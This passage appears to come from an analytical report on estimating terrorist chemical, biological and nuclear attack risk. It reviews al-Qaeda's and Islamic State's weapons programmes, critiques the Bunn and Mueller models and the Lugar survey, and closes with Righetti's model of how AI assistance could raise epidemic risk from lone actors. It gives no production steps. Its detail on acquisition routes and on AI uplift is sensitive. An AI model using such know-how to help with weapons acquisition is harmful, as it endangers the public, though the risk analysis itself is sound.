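Al-Qaeda then asked Jemaah Islamiah, an allied group in Southeast Asia, for a scientist. Jemaah Islamiah's operational leader, Hambali, supplied Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. Sufaat spent several months of 2001 trying to cultivate anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland* (2004). When the invasion of Afghanistan began that October, he fled to Pakistan and then Indonesia. There he asked a relative of Hambali's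 at a microbiology institute to help him restart the work, but the relative refused. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December.

Sources disagree about whether he ever had a dangerous strain. In its 2005 *Case Study* of al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, the WMD Commission, a presidential commission on US intelligence, described an extensive and well-organised programme at several sites. It cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of "Agent X", an unnamed biological agent, and had the equipment for limited production, but added that questions remained about the reports' reliability.

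Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, takes Agent X to be anthrax and doubts that al-Qaeda got so far. He finds nothing in the declassified letters to suggest that anyone had obtained a culture or started laboratory work, and he thinks the Kandahar site was probably not yet working. When he asked a member of the WMD Commission about the intelligence on al-Qaeda's biological work, the member said it deserved at least as much scepticism as earlier US claims about Iraq's.

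Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's efforts to find out what weapons al-Qaeda had, takes the programme more seriously in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010). According to his chronology, Sufaat spent a week in August 2001 briefing al-Zawahiri and Hambali on his reportedly successful work with a lethal strain.

Leitenberg's account has better public evidence behind it, because the claims of success rest on classified reports or on what al-Qaeda's members said. The 9/11 Commission warns that it couldn't question the detainees or their interrogators about such statements. But Leitenberg couldn't see the classified reports. An analyst should treat acquisition as unproven and check how much the estimate changes if Sufaat did have a strain. Either way, there is no good evidence that al-Qaeda produced a biological weapon.

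Before the war, US intelligence agencies judged that al-Qaeda had "probably" acquired a small quantity of Agent X, which may have overstated its progress. But they "entirely missed" the size of the programme, one counterterrorism official told the WMD Commission, and learned of it from papers found in Afghanistan. Without the invasion, the programme might have failed unnoticed and never entered any database.

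### Chemical and nuclear work

Al-Qaeda's chemical work in Afghanistan probably got further. Before the war, US analysts thought the group had almost certainly made small amounts of simple agents like those used in the First World War, but they doubted it could attack with anything more advanced. The WMD Commission found that this assessment barely changed in light of the evidence from Afghanistan, which included signs of tests on animals and of an attempt to make a blister agent.

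A group can make a small amount of an agent without having a weapon. In February 2002 the US commander in Afghanistan reported that searches of more than 110 sites had found no evidence that al-Qaeda had created a chemical or biological weapon. Leitenberg adds that al-Zawahiri dismissed an early attempt to make a nerve agent as a waste of effort and money. The war ended the remaining work at the production stage.

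Al-Qaeda's nuclear effort never completed the acquisition stage. In 1993 or 1994 the group tried to buy uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million, although the defector who later testified about the deal never saw what was in the container. In the summer of 2001 bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had run a Pakistani plutonium reactor. According to Mowatt-Larssen, Mahmood told bin Laden that a nuclear weapons programme would be too hard for al-Qaeda, and bin Laden asked what would happen if he already had the material. Pakistan detained Mahmood and several of his associates that autumn.

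By May 2002, experts from the CIA and the US Department of Energy had found no credible evidence that al-Qaeda had obtained fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. A cell in Saudi Arabia was still discussing buying three supposed Russian nuclear devices in the spring of 2003, shortly before Saudi intelligence made a series of arrests. The war and the arrests disrupted the search, but it would be misleading to attribute the failure to interdiction alone, because al-Qaeda had already been searching for about eight years without success.

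The agencies' judgement that bin Laden had no nuclear device appears to have been correct, but the WMD Commission found that analysts had reached it without any hard data. Its accuracy is therefore little reason to trust similar judgements about other groups.

### The New York subway plot

In December 2002, members of a Bahraini cell scouted the New York subway for an attack with cyanide gas. Mowatt-Larssen reports that al-Zawahiri called off the attack in March 2003 for "something better". Mowatt-Larssen describes the device the cell meant to use but doesn't say whether anyone had built one, so the evidence shows only that the plot reached the planning stage.

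Even the reason the plot ended is slightly uncertain. Mowatt-Larssen says that the authorities arrested the plotters after al-Zawahiri cancelled the attack, but one of the news reports he cites for the arrests is dated 24 February. If the dates are right, police may have stopped at least some of the cell before the cancellation.

Mowatt-Larssen thinks al-Qaeda's leaders ran the anthrax and nuclear programmes themselves but left crude poisons to individual cells. He argues that they chose weapons for their likely effect, not because they were easy to get, and could have carried out a small chemical attack if they had wanted to. If so, we can infer more from the absence of such attacks about the leaders' aims than about their technical ability. This seems plausible for simple industrial chemicals, which al-Qaeda in Iraq later used. The leaders' choice of weapons doesn't explain the lack of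 a nuclear or anthrax attack, since they wanted those weapons and didn't get them.

Some of the cells' plots were also less advanced than officials claimed. In January 2003 British police arrested a group in London, and a field test at a flat suggested that ricin was present. More specific laboratory tests soon showed that there was none. Leitenberg reports that a member of the laboratory's staff mistakenly told the police that there was ricin, and that two years later a United Nations (UN) group still described al-Qaeda's associates in Britain as having come close to an attack. An analyst who relied on the early reports would wrongly record that the group had produced ricin.

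### Chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria

Between October 2006 and June 2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out about 20 attacks on targets including homes and markets, using vehicle bombs that also carried chlorine (Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, 2018, *Islamic State Chemical Weapons*). The group became better at these attacks, and one in March 2007 exposed as many as 300 civilians. The campaign stopped soon afterwards.

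Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so the group could go from acquisition to use with little or no production. Its chlorine attacks are therefore evidence about acquisition and use, but not about how hard it is to make an agent. It is also unclear how many would count as mass-casualty attacks, because exposure to a gas doesn't always cause injury.

Islamic State was the first non-state group to produce a banned chemical agent and fire it in projectiles, according to *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (2017). An Iraqi scientist whom the group had forced to work for it confirmed that it made its weapons rather than taking them from captured stockpiles (WaterISAC's *How the Islamic State Developed Chemical Weapons*, 2019).

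Sources give very different numbers of chemical attacks by Islamic State. OODA Loop's *ISIS Used Chemical Arms at Least 52 Times in Syria and Iraq* (2016) takes its count from an independent analysis covering 2014 to late 2016. UNITAD, the UN team that investigated Islamic State's crimes in Iraq, lists an attack on Taza Khurmatu in March 2016 and at least 12 other possible uses of chemical weapons between 2014 and 2017. UNITAD's figure is lower partly because it covers only Iraq. Its investigators were also gathering evidence for criminal trials, which probably made them more cautious.

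Official confirmation can take years. In February 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons attributed an attack in the Syrian town of Marea to Islamic State, more than eight years after it happened (IDSA, 2024). According to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*, UNITAD's head said that courts had rarely, if ever, ruled on non-state groups' use of chemical weapons. A database that relied on convictions would therefore miss nearly all such attacks.

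The number of people harmed is just as uncertain. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that by December 2021 UNITAD had identified more than 3,000 victims of the group's chemical attacks. If more than 5,000 of the 5,845 injuries in Binder's database came from the Tokyo subway attack, fewer than 845 came from all the others, so the database can't include most of these victims. UNITAD may use a broader definition of a victim, or Binder may have recorded fewer injuries for some attacks.

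### What territory changed

Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014 and converted the university's laboratories for its chemical weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association. Controlling the city also let the group force scientists to work for it and run the laboratories without the risk of a police raid, whereas Aum had to hide its work from the police.

Holding territory also put the group close to its targets, since it was fighting a war and could use chemical weapons against nearby soldiers and towns. UNITAD found that its leaders authorised such attacks and paid rewards to the units that carried them out. But Binder and colleagues noticed that the group's propaganda hardly mentioned chemical weapons, and concluded that the group didn't expect much strategic benefit from them. Both findings could be right if the leaders saw chemical weapons as one more battlefield weapon.

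These advantages were weaker outside the territory Islamic State held. UNITAD reports that Iraqi authorities may have stopped four attempted chemical attacks in Baghdad between June and August 2016. Combining those four with the 13 possible attacks elsewhere in Iraq would imply that 76% of attempts (13 of 17) ended in an attack. That rate would underestimate the share of attempts that succeed on a battlefield and greatly overestimate the share that succeed in a city with a working police force.

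A safe base was not enough. Al-Qaeda had one in Afghanistan under the Taliban, but it lacked the laboratories and scientists that Islamic State had in Mosul. Even with these, Islamic State seems to have made little progress with biological weapons. UN investigators found that it tested biological agents on prisoners, but Binder records no attack with a pathogen in those years.

The ability to use chemical weapons doesn't determine how often a group uses them, either. *Islamic State and Al-Nusra* (Chapman, 2017) compares two jihadist groups in Syria. Both could carry out basic chemical attacks and had similar justifications for them, but their patterns of use differed.

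A fixed base is also easier for an army to destroy. Islamic State seems to have abandoned production after it lost Mosul in June 2017. No chemical attacks occurred outside the city once opposing forces had cut it off, which suggests that the group had no second production site. However, US intelligence believed that the group had set up a new chemical weapons cell in the Euphrates valley.

### How to count a programme that somebody stopped

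These cases ended for different reasons, and an analyst estimating how hard it is to make a weapon needs to keep those reasons separate. Four of the efforts to make a chemical or biological weapon illustrate this. The times are approximate and run from the start of each effort until it produced a usable weapon or ended.

| Effort | Time spent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda's anthrax work under Ahmed | 1 year | Failed to acquire a strain |
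| Al-Qaeda's anthrax work under Sufaat | 6 months | Stopped by the invasion |
| Al-Qaeda's chemical work in Afghanistan | 2.5 years | Stopped by the invasion |
| Islamic State's chemical work | 1 year | Produced a weapon |

If the two stopped efforts count as failures, the success rate is one in four. This understates technical success, because either effort might have worked if it had continued. Excluding them raises the rate to one in two, but it also discards three years of work that had not yet produced a weapon, which makes development look faster than it was.

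The analyst can instead treat the stopped efforts like plots that are still under way, and count only the time they used. Statisticians call such cases *censored*. If *s* efforts succeeded, *f* failed for technical reasons, and all the efforts together lasted *T* years, then the chance that a new effort succeeds within *t* years, if nobody stops it, is:

P(success within *t* years) = (*s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)) × (1 − e^(−(*s* + *f*)*t* ÷ *T*))

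Here *s* and *f* are both 1 and *T* is 5.

| Treatment of the two stopped efforts | Success within one year | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 14% | 25% |
| Left out | 32% | 50% |
| Treated as stopped from outside | 16% | 50% |

Leaving out the stopped efforts doubles the estimated chance of success within a year. It doesn't change the estimated chance of eventual success, because the formula assumes that the stopped efforts would have succeeded at the same rate as the others. Without that assumption, the data show only that one to three of the four efforts (25% to 75%) would have succeeded if none had been stopped.

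Separating the causes lets the analyst vary the rate of one while holding the others fixed. In these data, outside forces stopped efforts at a rate of 0.4 a year, while successes and technical failures each occurred at 0.2 a year. At those rates, 25% of efforts (0.2 ÷ 0.8) would eventually produce a weapon. If outside forces stopped efforts half as often, the share would rise to 33% (0.2 ÷ 0.6). But a single invasion stopped both al-Qaeda efforts, so the 0.4 is a poor guide to how often police stop efforts in an ordinary year.

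The estimates are also very sensitive to individual cases. Leitenberg mentions two attempts by insurgents in Iraq in 2002–2003 to make basic chemical agents, both of which failed even though several chemists helped. Adding them would cut the eventual success rate from 50% to 25%. If Ahmed and Sufaat instead worked on a single anthrax programme that the invasion stopped after two and a half years, the table would contain no technical failures and the eventual success rate would be an absurd 100%. The chance of success within one year would hardly change, at 15%, so it is the safer figure to report.

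The method works only if the outside cause had nothing to do with how well the effort was going. This assumption is reasonable for the invasion of Afghanistan, which was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and not to a laboratory in Kandahar. It is less reasonable for arrests, since careless groups are probably easier to catch. Police may also find advanced programmes more easily, because they require more equipment and people.

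Al-Zawahiri's cancellation of the subway plot should count as abandonment by the group rather than interdiction, which the Markov model in an earlier section treats as a separate end state. He may have cancelled the plot because he thought it would achieve too little, so an analyst can't assume that it would have done as well as the plots that went ahead.

The effect of an outside cause also depends on the stage at which it intervenes. Islamic State lost Mosul after it had made and used its weapons, so its programme counts as a success at both stages. The defeat reduced the number of later attacks, which an analyst has to estimate separately for any programme that reaches the point of using its weapons.

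## Estimates for the whole chain and how they have fared

Al-Qaeda searched for nuclear material for about eight years and apparently never got any. Nobody knows of a terrorist group that has done better, so anyone estimating the chance of nuclear terrorism must choose most of the conversion rates by judgement. Two academics made such estimates by multiplying the chances of passing each step. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, calculated a 29% chance of an attack within ten years. In 2008, John Mueller calculated that a single attempt had less than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding.

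### Bunn's model

Some earlier models gave every site with nuclear material a fixed chance of theft, so doubling the number of sites doubled the risk. Bunn, a researcher at Harvard, instead assumed that a few groups make a few attempts, however many sites there are.

In his main example, two groups are capable enough to have some chance of success. Each has a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a nuclear weapon or the material for one, for a combined rate of 0.6 attempts a year. The attempts follow four routes.

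| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black-market purchase | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Transfer from a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All routes | 100% | | 20% |

A group that succeeds then has a 40% chance of ending up with a bomb that works, and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance per attempt is therefore:

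0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

At 0.6 attempts a year, there would be six attempts in a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^6, or about 29%. Bunn needs no separate rate for the last stage, because a nuclear explosion in a city would almost certainly cause mass casualties.

He offers these inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own. Halving the success rates for every route and for making a working bomb reduces the ten-year risk to 8%. He also argues that a much lower risk would still justify a lot of spending. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, a 1% chance per decade is an expected loss of $40 billion.

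Little evidence supports the inputs. Bunn counts three to six known attempts in 15 years, which implies that each of two groups tried in 10–20% of years. He uses 30% to allow for undetected attempts, although those that failed should also lower the success rate. The known attempts alone would give a ten-year risk of 11–21%.

The success rate for black-market purchases is especially doubtful. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, point out that Bunn based his figures for this route on Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both failed to buy any material. Bunn himself says 20% may be too high. The rate matters a good deal because the black market is the route that groups are known to have tried. If every attempt used it, the ten-year risk would still be 29% at a success rate of 20%, but only about 3% at a rate of 2%.

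### Mueller's hurdles

Mueller divided the path into about 20 hurdles. A group has to assemble material, experts and a workshop, and at every point it risks detection, betrayal, a police sting or a blunder. He then gave every hurdle the same odds. If a group has an even chance at each one, its chance of clearing all 20 is:

0.5^20 ≈ 1 in 1 million

If it has a one-in-three chance at each, the result is about 1 in 3.5 billion.

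Bunn's chance per attempt is about 59,000 times Mueller's higher figure because Bunn's model has three steps and Mueller's has 20. Bunn's success rates of 20%, 40% and 70% are equivalent to about 38% per step, which is lower than Mueller's 50%. Using 50% for all three of Bunn's steps would raise the chance per attempt to 12.5% and the ten-year risk from 29% to 55%. Applying Bunn's 38% average to 20 steps would reduce the chance per attempt to about 1 in 220 million.

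| Number of steps | One-in-three chance at each | Even chance at each | 80% chance at each | 90% chance at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7% | 12.5% | 51% | 73% |
| 10 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 35% |
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1.2% | 12% |

The number of steps therefore accounts for the whole gap, so Mueller's calculation can be criticized for the multiple-stage fallacy. Dividing a task into smaller steps doesn't make it harder, so the chance of passing each step has to rise. If acquisition has a 20% chance of success and an analyst splits it into four hurdles, each needs a pass rate of about 67%. Mueller's 20 hurdles would give Bunn's 5.6% if groups passed each one 87% of the time.

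A long list of hurdles is still useful as a check, because someone who gives a single figure for acquisition may forget that the seller has to be genuine and the accomplices have to stay loyal. But nobody has separate data on each of 20 hurdles, and giving them all the same odds does not estimate them.

Three other assumptions affect the comparison:

- **Independence.** Both calculations treat the steps as independent, although able groups tend to do well at all of them. Suppose one group in a hundred would pass each of Mueller's hurdles 90% of the time, while the rest have even odds. The average chance of success rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 820. Bunn's result is less exposed to this problem, since he counts only groups that are already fairly capable.
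- **Second tries.** If a group could try each hurdle three times, even odds would become an 87.5% chance, and the chance of clearing all 20 would be 6.9%, slightly more than Bunn's figure. That is too generous, because a betrayal or a police sting usually ends the attempt. Allowing three tries at only ten of the hurdles gives about 1 in 3,900.
- **Number of attempts.** Bunn's six attempts per decade would turn Mueller's one in a million into about 1 in 175,000. To reach a 29% risk at Mueller's odds, terrorists would have to make about 100 attempts a day.

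Bunn's model is the better starting point because there is at least some evidence about broad stages such as acquisition. But his 29% estimate could still be wrong, and Mueller could be right that the risk is very low.

### Per attempt, per year and per decade

Bunn also used his model to compare policies. In one example, better security halves the success rates for both kinds of theft, cuts black-market success by 40% and reduces the number of attempts by 20%. The ten-year risk falls from 29% to 14%. In another, counterterrorism removes 20% of the groups and cuts the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%, and Bunn reports a fall to 9.4%.

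The second result is wrong. Bunn applied the 40% cut to the annual risk of 3.4% when he should have applied it to the 5.6% chance per attempt, so he counted the attempt rate twice. The correct figure is about 15%. In his model, counterterrorism and site security are about equally effective, although his published numbers make counterterrorism look clearly better.

Downes and Hobbs also mix units. They report that expert estimates of the annual probability of an attack range from 1 in 3 billion to more than 1 in 2. The low figure is Mueller's and applies to a single attempt. The high figure is from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and applies to a decade. At Bunn's attempt rate, Mueller's figure becomes about 1 in 6 billion a year. Allison's, taken as an even chance over a decade, becomes about 7% a year. The two still differ by a factor of about 400 million.

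### The Lugar survey

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives the results of a survey in which Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked experts directly for their estimates. He sent 132 surveys in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 people replied.

| Event | Five years: median | Five years: mean | Ten years: median | Ten years: mean |
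|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The mean estimate for a nuclear attack within ten years happens to match Bunn's 29%, but the survey question also covered attacks by governments. About a fifth of the experts thought a government was the more likely attacker.

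Lugar put the combined risk of any of these attacks as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He warned against compounding the separate answers, because the risks aren't independent. His figures are nevertheless close to the 48% and 67% that compounding the medians gives.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) found in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that both deadlines had passed and none of the attacks had occurred by the time they were writing, almost 20 years after the survey. The chemical question is the most debatable, because Lugar didn't define "numerous". Al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine attacks fell within the first five years, and Islamic State's chemical attacks began within ten. Whether these attacks count depends on how many deaths are enough, and on whether to include people killed by the explosion that released the gas.

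The experts also predicted how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and these forecasts are easier to judge. The median answers were two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006, was the only country to become one by any of the deadlines. Of the 77 experts who answered the ten-year question, 69 predicted at least two, as did 60 of the 63 who answered the twenty-year question. One of the respondents called the findings pessimistic in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009).

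A group that overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons so badly may well have overestimated the risk of attacks too. But a government's decision to build a bomb is very different from a terrorist group's attempt to steal one, so this is only indirect evidence.

Lugar and his staff chose the survey's experts from people they knew, and he cautioned that it wasn't a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing the survey ignored this warning. Scouras reports in *Framing the Questions* that the experts' estimates of the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years ranged from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. An unexpectedly large number of experts chose 50–59%, and some of them may have meant that they had no idea.

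### What a decade without an attack can show

Only the four experts who put the chance of a nuclear attack at 100% were definitely wrong. The decade without an attack doesn't show that the others were, because a forecast of 30% implies a 70% chance that there will be none.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of an attack in each decade and another gives 1%. The first expects a quiet decade with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.99. One quiet decade therefore favours the lower forecast by a factor of only:

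0.99 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4

Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would now give the lower one a 59% chance. It would take about 86 years without an attack to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. A single attack in one decade would favour the higher forecast by 30 to 1.

The survey asked all 85 experts about the same four kinds of attack. It therefore provides at most four results for each period, regardless of the number of experts, and these results aren't independent.

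The record is more informative about very high forecasts. Scouras collected several estimates of the chance of nuclear terrorism. Allison and the former US defence secretary William Perry put it at about 50% within a decade, while the weapons analyst David Albright put it below 1%. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated 10–20% per year for an attack on an American or European city. The table gives the chance of no attack from the year of each forecast to 2024 if the annual risk had stayed constant.

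| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Chance of no attack by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison and Perry | 2004 | About 50% per decade | 25% |
| Albright | 2005 | Less than 1% per decade | More than 98% |
| Bunn | 2006 | 29% per decade | 54% |
| Garwin | 2007 | 10–20% per year | 2–17% |

Garwin's estimate now looks too high, especially at the upper end. Arms Control Wonk (2007) published an early objection that the risk was about ten times lower because nuclear material is so hard to get. At that lower rate, the chance of no attack by 2024 would be 71–84%. Bunn's forecast easily fits the absence of an attack, but almost any lower forecast would too.

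The calculation assumes a constant risk, which the forecasters didn't necessarily expect. A chart from NDU Press (2018) shows that, under the same assumption, an annual risk of 10% makes an attack 99.5% likely within 50 years. Governments have spent billions of dollars on nuclear security since these forecasts, so some forecasters may have judged the risk correctly at the time but overestimated how long it would last.

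### Testing the earlier stages

Analysts can learn more by checking the rates a forecast implies for earlier stages, because those should happen more often than attacks. Bunn's example implies 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 successful acquisitions a year, or 1.2 per decade, compared with about 0.34 attacks per decade.

A forecaster who accepts all of Bunn's inputs except the 20% success rate for acquisition would have to lower that rate to about 0.6% to get a ten-year risk of 1%. Bunn and this forecaster would disagree much more about the chance of a decade without an acquisition than about the chance of a decade without an attack.

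| Observation after six attempts in ten years | Probability under Bunn's inputs | Probability under the rival's | Factor favouring the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71% | 99% | 1.4 |
| No acquisition | 26% | 96% | 3.7 |
| No known acquisition, if half come to light | 53% | 98% | 1.8 |

The last row allows for detection bias. Even if half of all acquisitions stayed secret, the absence of known acquisitions would be better evidence than the absence of attacks. A known acquisition by a terrorist group would favour Bunn's inputs by about 21 to 1, and it could be discovered before anyone had built a bomb.

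This test works only if the forecasters disagree about acquisition. If the rival believed that terrorists could get the material but couldn't build a working bomb, both forecasters would expect 1.2 acquisitions per decade, and a record of acquisitions couldn't show which was right. Forecasters therefore need to publish a rate for each stage. In his survey, Lugar asked experts how terrorists would most likely get a weapon, and about three-quarters named the black market, but he didn't ask how likely the terrorists were to succeed.

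Bunn divides the black-market route into two steps, in which a seller obtains material and then completes a deal with a buyer. By 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency had documented 18 seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so thieves had managed the first step. None of the known cases seems to have involved a real buyer. This suggests that finding a buyer is the main obstacle, though Bunn acknowledges that thieves who already have buyers may be the ones who don't get caught.

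Downes and Hobbs doubt that any of this can produce a meaningful probability. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning that there is too little relevant experience to support a number, and they compare it to an invasion by hostile aliens. They would use models to find out where analysts disagree and what to research next. They are probably right about a terrorist group's chance of building and detonating a bomb, since there are no cases to learn from. But they are too pessimistic about acquisition, where thefts, seizures and failed purchases provide some evidence, although governments have refused to confirm some of the incidents.

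## How AI assistance changes the calculation

Analysts who study AI use a chain of probabilities much as Bunn did when he compared policies. They estimate the risk without AI, decide which inputs AI would change and by how much, and recalculate the product.

AI could increase the number of people able to carry out an attack, how often they try, how long they persist, their chance of success at each stage, and the number of deaths if they succeed. *Uplift* is how much AI assistance changes a person's chance of completing a stage, compared with other tools. Researchers can measure uplift at some stages by giving AI to one group of volunteers and not to another, but they can't use such a trial to find out how many more people would want to start an epidemic.

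### Righetti's six inputs

Righetti's model of lone actors and epidemic viruses multiplies six numbers:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × practical success × attempt rate × P(epidemic, given release) × deaths per epidemic

He makes separate estimates for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else.

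The number of people at each level of training is one of the inputs with the best evidence. In the United States, about 2,600 people a year earn a relevant biology PhD and about 435,000 earn a science degree. Righetti multiplied these figures by the number of graduating classes still of working age, with a discount for older classes. He then estimated how many graduates could afford the equipment and scaled the result up to the world. He settled on 150,000 biology PhDs, 20 million science graduates and 200 million others.

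**Laboratory success** is the chance that somebody with a working laboratory could make a known virus without police interference. In one assessment that Righetti cites, 12 experts put it at 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. A survey he helped to run implied 11% for biology PhDs and 1% for science graduates. He also estimated it from error rates in other kinds of work. If the procedure has 14 difficult steps and each goes wrong 3% of the time, as surgical operations do, 65% of attempts succeed. If each goes wrong 16% of the time, a standard figure for complex tasks, 9% succeed. He chose 20% for PhDs, 1% for science graduates and 0.1% for others.

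**Practical success** depends on supplier checks, the police and everything else that a laboratory trial leaves out. Besides the ratios from START's database, Righetti looked at other difficult crimes. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War (6%) injured the target, and 18 of 23 sophisticated heists (78%) succeeded. He treats these rates as outer limits, but the range between them is too wide to narrow the estimate much.

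Righetti estimates a 20% chance that a release causes an epidemic. He multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it spreads, then rounds the result up from 16%. He withholds most of his reasoning on security grounds, so readers can't check it.

He assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, based on the severity of natural epidemics.

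### How he derives the attempt rate

In this model, an attempt is at least a month of serious effort to make a virus as a weapon. In START's database, Righetti found 13 cases from 1993 to 2024 in which individuals pursued a biological agent other than a toxin. About half of those whose education he could trace had a degree. Spread over 21 million science graduates and 30 years, that comes to about one attempt per 100 million graduates per year.

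His second comparison is with the 32 presidential plots. The United States had an average of about 175 million adults over the period, so the rate was about one plot per 400 million adults per year, or 0.0025 per million. Righetti's appendix gives this figure, but a table in his main text lists 32 plots per 400 million, which he rounds to 0.1 per million, more than 30 times too high.

The slip may have affected his results. His final rate for science graduates is 0.03 per million, which is about midway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. He doesn't say he calculated it this way, but if he did, the corrected figure would be about 0.005, and lowering all three groups' rates in proportion would cut the baseline risk to about a sixth of his estimate.

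Other considerations also support a higher estimate. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the United States seriously intend to use ricin, over 30 times the rate in public records. He also gives biology PhDs a rate of 0.3 per million, ten times that of science graduates, because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. Reviewers disagreed about this, and several thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised.

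If the rates apply to everyone in the three groups, they imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide. START's 13 recorded cases come to only 0.4 a year, and not all of those people would have wanted an epidemic. Either most attempts go unrecorded or the rates are too high.

### The results by group

In Righetti's main AI scenario, AI enables an extra ten in every 100 science graduates in a trial to make a virus within three months. It also helps people write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The table shows his inputs before and after AI assistance, with the risk recalculated for each group.

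| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Practical success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Epidemic, given release | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |
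| Share of total risk | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

The totals are 0.16% a year without AI and 1.14% with it. Righetti's figures are slightly lower, at 0.15% and 1.05%, probably because he simulated whole distributions instead of multiplying single values. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, despite being less than 0.1% of the people, but most of the risk with AI comes from science graduates.

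His summary tables label the practical-success row as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped". This label must be wrong, because the row's numbers nearly match the success rates in his detailed table. Taken literally, the label would also mean that the police stop two-thirds of PhDs but only a quarter of novices, whereas he argues that PhDs should do better than novices because they have more plausible reasons for their work.

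Anyone who copies Righetti's summary table into a new model and reads it literally could miss the mistake, because the baseline total would be a reasonable 0.18%. But the number of people able to make and use a virus would be about 306,000, compared with Righetti's 89,000, and the risk with AI would be 2.7%, more than twice his estimate.

He reports 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, but these appear to be the medians of his simulations rather than the means. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million already gives 3,750. If the simulated results roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as his ranges suggest, the means are about four times the medians.

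### What drives the sevenfold increase

The trial result that defines the scenario accounts for only about a third of the increase. The table adds the changes one at a time.

| Change | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| The other two groups' laboratory success also rises | 0.69% |
| The attempt rate doubles for science graduates and others | 1.14% |

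The last change contributes almost half of the increase, but only because it comes after AI has made many more people capable. Without any improvement in laboratory success, doubling those two attempt rates would raise the risk only from 0.16% to 0.20%. Righetti found the same interaction in his simulations. Raising science graduates' laboratory success to 10% alone left annual deaths below 10,000, and raising their attempt rate to one per million alone left annual deaths below 33,000. Doing both pushed annual deaths above 100,000.

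He doubles the attempt rate for everyone except PhDs because people are more likely to start something they expect to finish. Someone who thinks a weapon would take a year and have a 1% chance of working may not bother, but might try if they thought it would take three months and have a 20% chance. The argument is plausible, but no data support a factor of two. He also cites a finding that the COVID-19 pandemic did not seem to make al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, so greater awareness of a weapon doesn't always lead to more attempts.

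In the model, persistence affects only the chance of laboratory success. The median respondent in the survey gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months' work, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Most people would give up early, but about 85% of the successes would come from the few who kept going for at least six months. AI would therefore have to speed up the work a great deal to help the typical novice. It might also persuade people to keep trying longer, which Righetti mentions but doesn't include in his scenarios.

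Help with planning doesn't change any number in the table because Righetti assumes that it raises practical success just enough to offset the lower ability of the newly capable novices, compared with the few who could have managed without AI. If planning help made no difference and these novices succeeded 20% of the time, roughly his figure for novices in general, the total would be 0.95% instead of 1.14%, so the result doesn't depend heavily on this assumption.

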